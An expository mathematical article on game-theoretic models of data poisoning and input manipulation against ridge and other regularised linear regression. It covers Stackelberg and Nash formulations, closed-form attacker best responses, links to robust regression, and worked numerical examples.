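# Game-theoretic models of data poisoning against ridge and other regularised linear regression

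## Ridge regression, tampered data and the order of moves

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data used to fit a statistical model. Game-theoretic models describe it as a contest between the learner, the person or organisation that fits the model, and one or more people who can change the data and want to change the model's predictions. Linear regression suits such models because its fit has an exact formula, so one can often write down what each side will do instead of simulating it. Organisations also rely on linear regression for tasks such as forecasting electricity demand, valuing homes and predicting medical costs (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*).

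*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes how the fashion chain Zara predicts each week's demand by regression, partly from past sales and partly from requests that store managers send to the central warehouses. The managers' pay depends largely on sales in their own stores, and they can distort the data without breaking into any system because they supply some of it themselves. The paper quotes Caro and colleagues, who believed that managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that the warehouse would run short of a popular item.

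### Least squares with a penalty

Suppose a chain wants to predict a shop's weekly demand from a list of features x, such as its floor area and last year's sales. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its prediction is θᵀx, where θ is the vector of coefficients. The features of past shops form the rows of a matrix X, and their demands form a vector y. Least squares, the standard method, picks the θ that minimises the squared error ‖y − Xθ‖², the sum over all these shops of the squared gap between true and predicted demand.

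Least squares works badly when two features carry nearly the same information, since small changes in the data can then swing the coefficients widely. With more features than shops it has no unique answer at all. Ridge regression deals with both troubles by adding a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

‖y − Xθ‖² + μ‖θ‖²

where μ, the ridge penalty, is the weight the learner puts on keeping the coefficients small. (Textbooks usually write λ for it, but λ stands for something else below.) Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the solution in a few lines. The gradient of the expression with respect to θ is 2(XᵀX + μI)θ − 2Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Setting it to zero gives

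θ = (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The matrix XᵀX + μI is invertible for every positive μ, because θᵀ(XᵀX + μI)θ equals ‖Xθ‖² + μ‖θ‖², which is positive unless θ is zero. The name "ridge" goes back to Hoerl and Kennard, who used it in 1970 for the long flat trough that near-duplicate features create in the squared-error surface.

In an invented example, three shops have floor areas of 1, 2 and 3 (in hundreds of square metres) and weekly demands of 3, 5 and 5 (in hundreds of coats). With one feature and no intercept, θ is a slope. XᵀX = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and Xᵀy = 3 + 10 + 15 = 28, so the slope is 28/(14 + μ), which shrinks as the penalty weight μ grows.

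| Ridge penalty μ | Slope θ | Predicted demands | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain least squares) | 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 | 3.875 |
| 14 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 17 |

The slope shrinks towards zero and fits the past data less well, but it also varies less from one sample of shops to the next. With a well-chosen μ, predictions for new shops can improve overall. Learners usually choose μ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with each candidate value on part of the data, measuring its error on the rest, and keeping the value with the lowest error.

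With several features, the shrinkage is uneven. Bandeira and colleagues show that along each principal direction of the data, ridge regression with penalty μ keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + μ) of the least-squares coefficient, where σ² measures how much the data spread in that direction. For the three shops, σ² is 14, so a penalty of 2 keeps 14/16 of the slope. If σ² were 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a penalty of 1 would keep 100/101 of the first coefficient and half of the second. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the simple case where σ² = 1 in every direction and the ridge estimate is the least-squares estimate divided by 1 + μ.

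A shorter θ also lowers the limit on how far someone can move a prediction by tampering with the input. Shifting an input by a vector δ changes the prediction by θᵀδ, which is at most ‖θ‖ times ‖δ‖ in absolute value.

### Before the fit or after it

In the three-shop example with a penalty of 2, the middle shop needs 5 and gets a forecast of 3.5. If its manager falsely reports a demand of 8, Xᵀy rises from 28 to 34, the slope becomes 34/16 = 2.125, and the shop's forecast rises to 4.25, closer to what it needs. The largest shop's forecast, already slightly too high at 5.25, rises to 6.375, because the false report changes the model used for every shop. This is an example of training-data poisoning, which means altering or adding data before the learner fits the model.

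Now suppose the manager reports honestly and the learner fits the slope of 1.75. Head office later asks for the floor area to make next week's forecast, and the manager enters 3 instead of 2. The shop's forecast rises from 3.5 to 5.25, but the slope and the other shops' forecasts do not change. This is test-time manipulation, the altering of inputs to an already fitted model.

The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction. It places poisoning, where an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, in the training stage, and "evasion", its word for test-time manipulation, in the deployment stage. It lists linear regression among the models for which researchers have built poisoning attacks that degrade predictions indiscriminately.

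### Costs and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a cost for each player that depends on what everybody chose. The learner's cost is squared error, usually with the ridge penalty added, on the data that the model will actually face. For the attacker, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, use a form that is now standard in this line of work. The attacker has a target z for each data point, meaning the prediction the attacker wants the model to make, as against the true value y. The attacker replaces the input x by an altered input x̂ so as to minimise

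(θᵀx̂ − z)² + λ‖x̂ − x‖².

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the target, and the second penalises tampering. The modification cost λ (γ in Wei and colleagues' notation) is the penalty per unit of squared change, so a small λ means a strong attacker.

A change that lowers one of these two costs does not always raise the other. Suppose the true value is 5, the attacker's target is 10, and the model currently predicts 2. Moving the prediction up to 5 cuts the learner's squared error from 9 to 0 and the attacker's from 64 to 25, so both gain. Their interests clash only between 5 and 10. What the attacker spends on tampering also does not benefit the learner. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from phished account details. That aim conflicts with an email provider's aim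 of catching spam without blocking honest mail, but the two are not exact opposites. A learner that prepares for an opponent who only wants to do damage will often be too pessimistic, and may give up accuracy for protection it does not need.

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the others have chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the usual prediction when players choose without seeing each other's moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a choice first, and the follower sees it and responds. The leader therefore considers how the follower would respond to each possible choice before committing.

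The order of moves can change the result even when the costs stay the same. In this invented example, the learner chooses between a steep model, which is accurate on clean data but easy for the attacker to manipulate, and a flatter one. Each cell gives the learner's cost and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker leaves the data alone | Attacker alters the data |
|---|---|---|
| Steep model | 1, 4 | 5, 2 |
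| Flat model | 3, 4 | 6, 5 |

The steep model gives the learner a lower loss whatever the attacker does. If both choose at once, the Nash equilibrium is therefore for the learner to choose the steep model and the attacker to alter the data, which gives the learner a loss of 5. If the learner can visibly commit to a model before the attacker chooses, it does better with the flat model, because altering the data is then no longer worth the effort and the learner's loss is only 3. This works only if the commitment is binding. If the learner could secretly switch back to the steep model after the attacker had decided to leave the data alone, it would do so, and an attacker who foresaw this would alter the data.

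According to Brückner and Scheffer, a learner can safely play its part of a Nash equilibrium only if the adversary is rational, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary knows nothing about the chosen model. If there are several equilibria, the two sides may play strategies from different ones. They point out that the last condition fails whenever an attacker can probe the model, as a spammer does by sending test messages through a filter.

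Committing first makes the learner's problem harder to compute, because it becomes a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints. Such problems are hard in general, even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Regression with squared costs is easier because the attacker's reply has a closed form, which the learner can substitute into its own cost.

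### Four orders of moves

Research on tampered regression uses four different games, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

| Game | Who moves when | What the players see | Which data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner first | The learner commits to θ; the attacker replies | The attacker sees θ | Inputs, after the fit |
| Simultaneous | Learner and attacker choose at once | Neither sees the other's choice | Inputs to which the learner will apply the model |
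| Training-data attack | The attacker tampers; the learner then fits | The attacker knows or guesses the fitting method; the learner gets the mixed data without knowing which points are false | Training inputs and values, before the fit |
| Reporting | The learner publishes its algorithm; many contributors report; the algorithm produces θ | Contributors know the algorithm; the learner receives only their reports | Training values y, before the fit |

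Only the training-data attack and the reporting game are poisoning in the strict sense. The learner-first and simultaneous games concern test-time manipulation, though many of the closed-form results come from them. Their notation makes them look like poisoning because the learner has no future data and so simulates the attack on its training sample. It works out what the attacker would do to each row if the model were θ, then picks the θ that does best on the sample altered in this way. Brückner and Scheffer warn that the transformed sample "must not be mistaken for test data", which the attacker will produce only later.

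Not every paper heeds this warning. Wei and colleagues write that the data provider manipulates training data after observing the learner's model, which conflates the simulated attack with the real one. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) states the timing clearly. The adversary observes the weights and changes inputs "at application time", and an ordinary ridge regression serves as the learner that ignores the threat. However, the paper's label "Nash" can mislead, because it refers to the learner that anticipates the attack and commits first.

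The games about fitted models still matter to poisoning because they show how a learner can build a tamper-resistant model from clean data. The two kinds of tampering can also overlap. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) observe in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that many models need regular updating as new data arrive. If a learner refits on inputs that an earlier model has scored, an input altered to fool this month's model becomes a training point for next month's.

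*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) models a learner-first game with several learners, who commit at the same time before one attacker responds to all of them. The learners play a Nash game with one another and a Stackelberg game against the attacker.

A training-data attack reverses the roles in the bilevel problem, so the attacker is formally the leader and the learner the follower. In the version that Jagielski and colleagues study, the attacker adds a limited number of points, choosing both their features and their response values to maximise the model's error on clean data, given that the learner will fit its usual regression to the combined set. The learner is an unusual follower because it applies ridge regression, or whatever method it had already chosen, to data it assumes is untampered. Brückner and Scheffer thought it unnatural for the adversary to lead, because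 in the models they had in mind the adversary discloses how future data will differ before the learner commits. That objection does not apply to poisoning, because the attacker discloses nothing.

Moving second does not always require deception. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) cites collective action as a setting where the learner moves second, and constructs a regression example in which a richer set of features leaves the learner worse off.

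The reporting game has no single attacker. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) models contributors who each have public features and a private true value, and who report a value that may be false. Some may be honest, and the learner cannot tell which. The others want the model's prediction at their own point to be as close as possible to their true value, and have no interest in harming anyone else. Hossain and Shah call the resulting errors strategic noise and place them between random noise, which is too benign to describe such contributors, and adversarial noise, which is too hostile. The algorithm is fixed before the contributors report, so the relevant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among them. Zara's managers fit this model fairly well if they inflate requests to secure the stock they need. A manager who would gladly take any quantity of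 a scarce coat fits it less well, because that manager has no true value to aim for.

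## The attacker's best response to a known linear model

In the learner-first game, the attacker sees the fitted linear model and then changes an input x to x′, while the training data and the true value y stay the same. The attacker chooses x′ to minimise its cost, a problem that takes only a few lines of algebra to solve when the costs are squared.

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) uses health insurance as an example. An insurer fits a model of medical costs to records that it has checked. New customers then supply their own details, and some falsify them to get a cheaper quote. The target z is $100 below the customer's true cost for a modest cheat and $300 below it for a bolder one. In a second example, on wine ratings, a producer's target is the higher of the wine's true score and some threshold. The algebra is the same whether the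 target is far from the true value or equal to it.

### The reply, step by step

The attacker with a target z chooses x′ to minimise the cost already introduced,

(θᵀx′ − z)² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

At the minimum the gradient with respect to x′ is zero:

2(θᵀx′ − z)θ + 2λ(x′ − x) = 0.

Dividing by 2λ and rearranging gives x′ − x = θ(z − θᵀx′)/λ. The unknown x′ still appears on both sides, but on the right it appears only inside (z − θᵀx′)/λ, which is a single number. Call that number t. Then x′ = x + tθ, and the new prediction is θᵀx′ = θᵀx + t‖θ‖². Putting this into the definition of t gives

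λt = z − θᵀx − t‖θ‖², so t = (z − θᵀx)/(λ + ‖θ‖²).

The best response is therefore

x′ = x + θ(z − θᵀx)/(λ + ‖θ‖²).

It is the only one, because the attacker's cost is strictly convex in x′ whenever λ is positive. Multiplying by θᵀ gives the prediction that the model now makes:

θᵀx′ = (1 − a)θᵀx + az, where a = ‖θ‖²/(λ + ‖θ‖²).

The new prediction is a weighted average of the old one and the target, with weight *a* on the target. If *a* is one half and the insurer's model was exactly right about a customer who wants $300 off, that customer gets $150 off.

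Papers usually write the reply for all rows of the data at once, as X′ = (λX + zθᵀ)(λI + θθᵀ)⁻¹, where z is now the vector of targets. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* obtains this from the same zero-gradient condition, as the one-learner case of a longer formula. The inverse looks awkward but has a simple form by the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for inverting a matrix after adding the product of two vectors to it:

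(λI + θθᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − θθᵀ/(λ + ‖θ‖²)).

Multiplying this out gives the row-by-row best response above. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to get the altered predictions. Its introduction loosely refers to altered training data, but in its equations the attack again comes after the model is fitted.

The example used from here on has one feature and one data point, with x = 1, y = 1 and λ = 1. Suppose the learner has chosen θ = 1, which predicts the true value exactly. Then a = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

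- An attacker with target z = 0 changes x from 1 to 0.5, and the prediction falls to 0.5.
- An attacker with target z = 2 changes x from 1 to 1.5, and the prediction rises to 1.5.

In both cases the learner's squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The attacker's total cost falls from 1 with no tampering to 0.5, of which 0.25 is the squared distance still left to the target and 0.25 is the cost of tampering. In general, the attacker's cost falls from (z − θᵀx)² to (1 − a)(z − θᵀx)². The attacker always stops short of the target because closing the last small part of the gap barely reduces the squared distance, while each further step adds more to the tampering cost than the one before.

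### Why large coefficients give the attacker leverage

The attacker moves the input in the direction of θ because this achieves a given change in the prediction with the shortest move. Any proposed change can be split into a part along θ and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the prediction θᵀx′, but it adds to the squared length, on which the attacker is penalised. For example, if θ = (2, 1) and the attacker wants to raise the prediction by 5, changing the features by (2, 1) does so with a squared length of 5. Changing only the first feature requires a change of 2.5, with a squared length of 6.25, and changing only the second requires a change of 5, with a squared length of 25. The attack with the smallest penalty changes every feature that has a nonzero coefficient, in proportion to that coefficient.

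More generally, the smallest change that shifts a prediction by d has squared length d²/‖θ‖², so the attacker incurs a penalty of λd²/‖θ‖². For a given shift, this penalty falls as the coefficients grow. With λ = 1, the attacker's target gets a weight of only 0.2 when ‖θ‖² = 1/4. The weight rises to 0.5 at ‖θ‖² = 1, 0.8 at 4 and 0.9 at 9. Bishop and colleagues also note that a learner who picks a longer coefficient vector makes manipulation easier, and that the predictions then drift towards what the attacker wants. The drift is slower when λ is large.

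A value of λ in the formula means little until the scale of the features is fixed. If the three-shop model of demand measured floor area in square metres instead of hundreds of square metres, the coefficient on floor area would be a hundred times smaller, and the same λ would penalise the same false claim 10,000 times as heavily.

A single λ also treats all features as equally easy to falsify, but a customer can understate a reported weight by a few kilos more easily than a documented age by a decade. If each feature j has its own penalty λⱼ, the same derivation holds with ‖θ‖²/λ replaced by the sum of θⱼ²/λⱼ over the features, and the attacker changes each feature in proportion to θⱼ/λⱼ. A feature that nobody can falsify, such as the constant feature whose coefficient is the intercept, has an infinite λⱼ and drops out of the sum.

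### The cost that the reply leaves the learner

Let e = θᵀx − y be the clean error, the error that the model would make on the untouched input. After the attack the error is

(1 − a)e + a(z − y),

and its square is the learner's induced cost at that point, a function of θ alone, since a and e both depend on θ. The learner adds it up over the training rows, simulating on each the attack it expects on future inputs. In vector form the sum is

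‖(λXθ + ‖θ‖²z)/(λ + ‖θ‖²) − y‖².

Not every future input need come from an attacker. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* gives each a probability β of having been altered, which leads to the mixed cost

(1 − β)‖Xθ − y‖² + β‖(λXθ + ‖θ‖²z)/(λ + ‖θ‖²) − y‖²,

to which a ridge learner adds μ‖θ‖². In the running example, with θ = 1 and β = 0.2, the mixed cost is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for either target.

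To write this cost down, the learner needs λ and a value of z for every training row. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that needing the z values is a weakness of their method. An insurer, for example, can check a customer's medical records but may be unable to find out what quote the customer hoped for.

The formula also covers attacks that help the learner. If x = y = λ = 1 as before but the learner uses θ = 0.5, the clean prediction of 0.5 is too low and a = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The attacker with z = 2 moves the prediction to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, which cuts the learner's squared error from 0.25 to 0.04. The attacker with z = 0 moves it to 0.4 and raises the squared error to 0.36.

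The induced cost need not be convex in θ, meaning that the graph can rise above the straight line joining two of its points. With z = 0, the running example gives

(1 − θ/(1 + θ²))².

This equals 0.25 at θ = 1, 0.49 at θ = 3 and about 0.65 at θ = 5. The function is not convex, because its value at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two outer values, which is about 0.45. As θ grows, a approaches 1, the prediction approaches the target, and the function levels off at (z − y)², which is 1 here, whereas a convex function that has started to rise cannot level off.

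Clean data and a ridge penalty both counteract nonconvexity, because they add terms that curve upwards everywhere. In the running example with z = 0, the mixed cost is convex over all θ as long as β stays below about 0.36. With β = 1, a ridge penalty μ of about 1.75 also makes it convex. When the cost is not convex, a descent method can stop at a point that is not the global minimum. Wei and colleagues therefore class the learner's problem as a nonconvex bilevel program, although Bishop and colleagues had already found a way to reach its global minimum.

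### Three other attackers

The attacker with a target is the most studied, but three other attackers also have closed-form best responses. These are easiest to derive in terms of d, the shift in the prediction, using the fact that the smallest change that produces this shift has squared length d²/‖θ‖².

**An attacker who wants the lowest possible prediction.** Brückner and Scheffer have in mind a spammer, who cares only that the filter's score is low, whatever the message really is. A customer who wants the cheapest quote obtainable, with no particular figure in view, fits as well. This attacker minimises

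θᵀx′ + (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

Setting the gradient θ + λ(x′ − x) to zero gives the best response x′ = x − θ/λ, which lowers the prediction by ‖θ‖²/λ. The factor of one half in the objective is a convention; without it the fall would be half as large. The shift is the same at every data point because this attacker has no target, so its incentive to lower the prediction never weakens. In the running example at θ = 1, the prediction drops from 1 to 0, twice as far as under the attacker with z = 0. The learner's squared error becomes (e − ‖θ‖²/λ)². For an attacker who wants a high prediction, the minus sign becomes a plus.

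**A purely hostile attacker who pays for changes.** This attacker has no wish except to make the model wrong, and maximises

(θᵀx′ − y)² − λ‖x′ − x‖².

In terms of the shift, the problem is to maximise (e + d)² − λd²/‖θ‖². For large shifts the gain grows like d² and the bill like λd²/‖θ‖². If λ is smaller than ‖θ‖², the gain outruns the bill, and the attacker can push the error up without limit. If λ is larger than ‖θ‖², setting the derivative to zero gives d = e‖θ‖²/(λ − ‖θ‖²), and the maximum is

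λe²/(λ − ‖θ‖²).

This is the attacker's payoff, the squared error minus the penalty for the attack. It is also the learner's loss if the game is zero-sum, because the attacker's penalty then counts as the learner's gain. The squared error that the learner suffers is larger, λ²e²/(λ − ‖θ‖²)². In the running example at θ = 0.5, the attacker lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 1/3. The squared error is then 4/9 and the penalty is 1/9, so the payoff is 1/3. At θ = 1 the example is on the boundary λ = ‖θ‖². The clean error there is zero, so the squared error and the penalty cancel whatever the attacker does. If the clean error at this boundary were not zero, the attacker's payoff would be unbounded.

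**A hostile attacker with a length budget.** Here tampering is free up to a distance ε and impossible beyond it. The largest shift available is ε‖θ‖, and the attacker uses all of it to push the prediction further from the truth, which makes the learner's cost

(|e| + ε‖θ‖)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state the result for any norm used to measure the attacker's change. If the attacker may move each feature separately by up to ε, the sum of the absolute coefficients replaces ‖θ‖. The lasso, a relative of ridge regression that sets many coefficients exactly to zero, penalises the same sum.

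The table lists the induced costs, with e = θᵀx − y and a = ‖θ‖²/(λ + ‖θ‖²). The last column gives the value of each cost in the running example at θ = 0.5.

| Attacker | Prediction after the attack | Induced cost | Convex in θ? | Cost at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | θᵀx | e² | Yes | 0.25 |
| Target z, price λ | (1 − a)θᵀx + az | ((1 − a)e + a(z − y))² | Not in general | 0.36 for z = 0; 0.04 for z = 2 |
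| Lowest prediction, price λ/2 | θᵀx − ‖θ‖²/λ | (e − ‖θ‖²/λ)² | Not in general | 0.56 |
| Hostile, price λ | y + λe/(λ − ‖θ‖²) | λe²/(λ − ‖θ‖²), counting the attacker's spending as the learner's gain | Yes, where ‖θ‖² < λ | 0.33 |
| Hostile, budget ε | θᵀx ± ε‖θ‖, away from y | (∣e∣ + ε‖θ‖)² | Yes | 0.56 for ε = 0.5 |

The learner's problem is guaranteed to be convex only when the attacker is hostile. For any fixed altered input, the learner's squared error is convex in θ, and subtracting the attacker's penalty for altering the input, which does not depend on θ, leaves it convex. A hostile attacker picks the altered input that makes this function largest, and the maximum of a collection of convex functions is convex. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that, for the length budget, convexity follows immediately from the formula. An attacker with a target is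 more realistic but does not pick the input that is worst for the learner, so the argument fails and the learner's computation is harder.

### Hostile attackers and robust regression

Statisticians had already studied the attacker with a length budget as part of robust regression, in the sense used here. This method assumes that an unknown matrix Δ of disturbances may have contaminated the feature matrix X, and chooses θ to minimise the largest value of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖ over all Δ in some permitted set. The disturbance may be measurement error or rounding rather than the work of an opponent, in which case planning for the worst is a precaution.

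Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the permitted set lets each row of Δ have length up to ε, robust regression picks the same θ as a learner who minimises the sum of (|e| + ε‖θ‖)² over the data points. The rows vary independently, so the worst case for the whole data set combines the worst cases for each row. They contrast this with a set that limits each column of Δ, the total disturbance to one feature across all the data points. That limit leads to the square-root lasso, which minimises ‖y − Xθ‖ plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. A limit on rows suits customers who each falsify their own form, while a limit on columns is closer to a set of instruments, each with its own overall inaccuracy.

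A third possibility is a single budget for the whole matrix, which the attacker can divide among the rows freely. If the sum of all squared changes is at most ρ², the worst-case residual norm is ‖y − Xθ‖ + ρ‖θ‖. Bishop and colleagues cite a theorem of El Ghaoui and Lebret that minimising this is equivalent to ridge regression with a particular penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives that penalty as μ = ρ‖y − Xθ‖/‖θ‖, evaluated at the solution, provided the residual and coefficient vectors are both nonzero. Ordinary ridge regression on clean data therefore already guards against an attacker with a shared budget, whose size depends on the data as well as on μ.

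When each row has its own budget, the match with ridge is only approximate. Summed over n data points, the worst-case loss is the squared error, plus a ridge penalty nε²‖θ‖² with μ = nε², plus a cross term equal to 2ε‖θ‖ times the sum of the absolute errors. The cross term penalises large coefficients more heavily when the model fits badly. On records of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the coefficients shrank in very similar ways under ridge regression and under training against this attack, except that a large enough ε set them all to exactly zero, which ridge regression does not do at any finite μ.

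Price and budget are two descriptions of the same hostile attacker. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, let an adversary move the data points of a sample subject to a limit δ on the average squared change. They show that the worst average loss equals the smallest value, over all prices λ, of λδ plus the average of what a hostile attacker would earn at that price. Substituting λe²/(λ − ‖θ‖²) and writing M for the mean squared clean error turns this into minimising

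λδ + λM/(λ − ‖θ‖²)

over λ greater than ‖θ‖². The minimum lies at λ = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ‖√(M/δ), and its value is (√M + √δ‖θ‖)², which is the formula in their theorem. The matching price exceeds ‖θ‖² whenever the clean error is not zero, so the unlimited losses that a hostile attacker can cause at a low fixed price do not arise under a budget. If the adversary may also alter y at the same price, √(‖θ‖² + 1) replaces ‖θ‖. Blanchet and colleagues call their adversary artificial. It stands for the ways in which future data may differ from the sample, and nobody has touched the training data.

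### Other convex losses

Under the length budget, the attacker's best response hardly depends on whether the loss is squared, linear or of another form. Ribeiro and colleagues show that if the loss is a convex, non-decreasing function of the absolute error |e|, the attacker still pushes the prediction ε‖θ‖ further from the truth, so the learner's loss is evaluated at |e| + ε‖θ‖.

For an attacker who pays for changes, Brückner and Scheffer give a general condition. Suppose the attacker's loss ℓ is a convex function of the prediction with a continuous derivative ℓ′, and the attacker minimises

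ℓ(θᵀx′) + (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

The zero-gradient condition is ℓ′(θᵀx′)θ + λ(x′ − x) = 0, so the change again runs along θ. The reply is x′ = x + τθ, where the number τ solves

λτ = −ℓ′(θᵀx + τ‖θ‖²).

This equation defines τ implicitly. It has exactly one solution because the left side rises steadily with τ, while the right side never rises, since the derivative of a convex function never falls. With a squared or linear loss, the equation is linear in τ, and solving it gives the two replies derived earlier. In their version, each data point also has its own weight in the attacker's loss, which amounts to a lower λ for the points the attacker cares about most.

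Their main example is the logistic loss, log(1 + eᵖ) for a prediction p. It grows almost in proportion to p when p is high and flattens out near zero when p is very low, so it describes a sender who gains a lot from lowering a high spam score but little from lowering one that is already low. Its derivative is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ). The resulting equation for τ has no elementary solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. In the running example at θ = 1, τ is about −0.60 and the prediction falls from 1 to about 0.40. The linear attacker, whose incentive to lower the prediction stays constant, lowers it to 0.

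In Brückner and Scheffer's theorem, the learner chooses θ and one τ per data point, subject to this equation at every point. The problem is generally not jointly convex in θ and the τ values, and the standard methods they recommend guarantee only a local solution.

Brückner and Scheffer computed how many words a sender with logistic loss would change in each email. With the smallest penalty on changes that they tried, the simulated sender added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate message. With a penalty 256 times larger, it changed fewer than 2 words per spam message and none in legitimate ones. The penalty was the same for both kinds of email. They explain that legitimate messages changed so little because sender and recipient want the same outcome for them.

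The theorem has two conditions that real attacks can break. The attacker's loss must be convex, which rules out the hostile attacker, whose loss is the learner's with the sign reversed, because both losses can be convex only if they are linear. The attacker must also be free to move the features anywhere. If x in the running example is a floor area, it cannot be negative, so the attacker who wants the lowest prediction cannot carry out the reply x′ = 1 − θ once θ exceeds 1 and can at best report an area of zero. The reply therefore has a kink at θ = 1, where it has no derivative with respect to θ. Brückner and Scheffer identify such kinks as the main obstacle to solving the learner's problem when the inputs have limits.

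## When the learner commits first

In the learner-first game, the learner fits θ to clean training data, and the attacker later alters the inputs to the fitted model. The learner's task is to minimise the induced cost

‖(1 − a)Xθ + az − y‖², where a = ‖θ‖²/(λ + ‖θ‖²).

The minimiser is the learner's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the papers that solve this problem exactly, it is called the Stackelberg prediction game with least-squares loss. Their version has no ridge penalty (μ = 0) and every future input comes from an attacker (β = 1), so any shrinkage in their solutions is a response to the attack alone.

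### Why squared costs make the problem tractable

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A small example shows how this difficulty can arise even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. The leader picks a number v between 0 and 1, and the follower picks the largest t that exceeds neither v nor 1 − v. This t is zero only when v is 0 or 1, so a large enough penalty on t forces the leader to treat v as a yes-or-no choice. A problem with many such choices can encode scheduling, route planning and other hard problems.

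The follower's limits on t create the trouble in this example. The attacker in the least-squares game has no such limits, and its reply is a smooth formula. The induced cost is still not convex, but all the nonconvexity comes from one number, ‖θ‖². If the learner fixes the length of θ, *a* is constant and the cost is an ordinary squared error, and algorithms can find its global minimum over all θ of that length. Repeating this for many lengths and keeping the best result would solve the game to any desired accuracy. The same approach works with a ridge penalty, which is constant once the length is fixed, and with a share of honest customers, who add a second squared error.

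### From the induced cost to a sphere

With neither a ridge penalty nor honest customers, the learner does not need to search over lengths. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a change of variables that turns the whole game into one least-squares problem on a sphere. Let α = ‖θ‖²/λ, so that a = α/(1 + α), and define

θ̃ = 2θ/(√λ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

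The new variables always lie on the unit sphere. Since ‖θ‖² = λα, the squared length of θ̃ is 4α/(1 + α)², and

‖θ̃‖² + α̃² = (4α + (α − 1)²)/(1 + α)² = (1 + α)²/(1 + α)² = 1.

The prediction after the attack is linear in them. The definitions give (1 − a)θ = (√λ/2)θ̃ and a = (1 + α̃)/2, so the induced cost becomes

‖(√λ/2)Xθ̃ + (α̃/2)z − (y − z/2)‖².

To turn a solution on the sphere back into a model, the learner computes

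θ = √λ θ̃/(1 − α̃).

The coordinate α̃ measures how much influence the attacker has. It is −1 for the model θ = 0, which gives the attacker no influence. It is 0 when the clean prediction and the target have equal weight, and it approaches 1 as the coefficients grow without bound.

The point α̃ = 1 corresponds to no finite model, so Wang and colleagues assume that the original problem has a solution and prove that the sphere then has an optimal point with α̃ below 1. This assumption fails, for example, when every target z equals the true value y, so that the attackers want accurate predictions, and no linear model fits the clean data perfectly. The error at each point is then 1 − a times the clean error. Longer coefficient vectors can bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero, because the attackers move the predictions closer to the true values, but no finite θ makes it exactly zero.

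The sphere is not a convex set, yet there is a simple test for a global minimum. Write r for the vector made of θ̃ and α̃, so that the cost has the form rᵀHr + 2gᵀr plus a constant. A point r on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when some number ν satisfies

(H + νI)r = −g, where H + νI has no negative eigenvalue.

We can show that these conditions are enough by adding ν(rᵀr − 1) to the cost, which changes nothing on the sphere, where rᵀr = 1. If H + νI has no negative eigenvalue, the new function is convex over the whole space, and the equation means that r minimises it there. Since r lies on the sphere, it also minimises the original cost on the sphere.

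### The running example solved

In the running example x = y = λ = 1, so the sphere is a circle and the cost is

(θ̃/2 + zα̃/2 − 1 + z/2)².

For z = 0, the objective is (θ̃/2 − 1)². Its lowest value on the circle is 0.25, at θ̃ = 1 and α̃ = 0, which gives θ = 1. The global test holds with ν = 1/4. A learner who ignored the attacker would also choose θ = 1, so anticipating the attacker does not change the learner's choice in this case.

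For z = 2 the cost is (θ̃/2 + α̃)², which is zero when α̃ = −θ̃/2. Two points on the circle satisfy this. One is θ̃ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 with α̃ = −1/√5 ≈ −0.447, and it gives

θ = 0.894/1.447 ≈ 0.618.

The learner's loss is zero, compared with 0.25 for a learner who ignores the attack. The other point, θ ≈ −1.618, also gives zero loss, but only because the attacker raises the clean prediction of −1.618 to 1. Any ridge penalty, or even a small share of honest customers, would rule this point out.

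The two targets call for different amounts of shrinkage because a larger θ both raises the clean prediction and gives the attacker more weight. With z = 0, the attacker pulls the prediction down to θ/(1 + θ²). This reaches its maximum of one half at θ = 1, beyond which the attacker's extra weight outweighs the gain in the clean prediction. With z = 2, the attacker pulls upwards, so the learner can aim for a clean prediction of 0.618 and the attacker's reply adds the missing 0.382.

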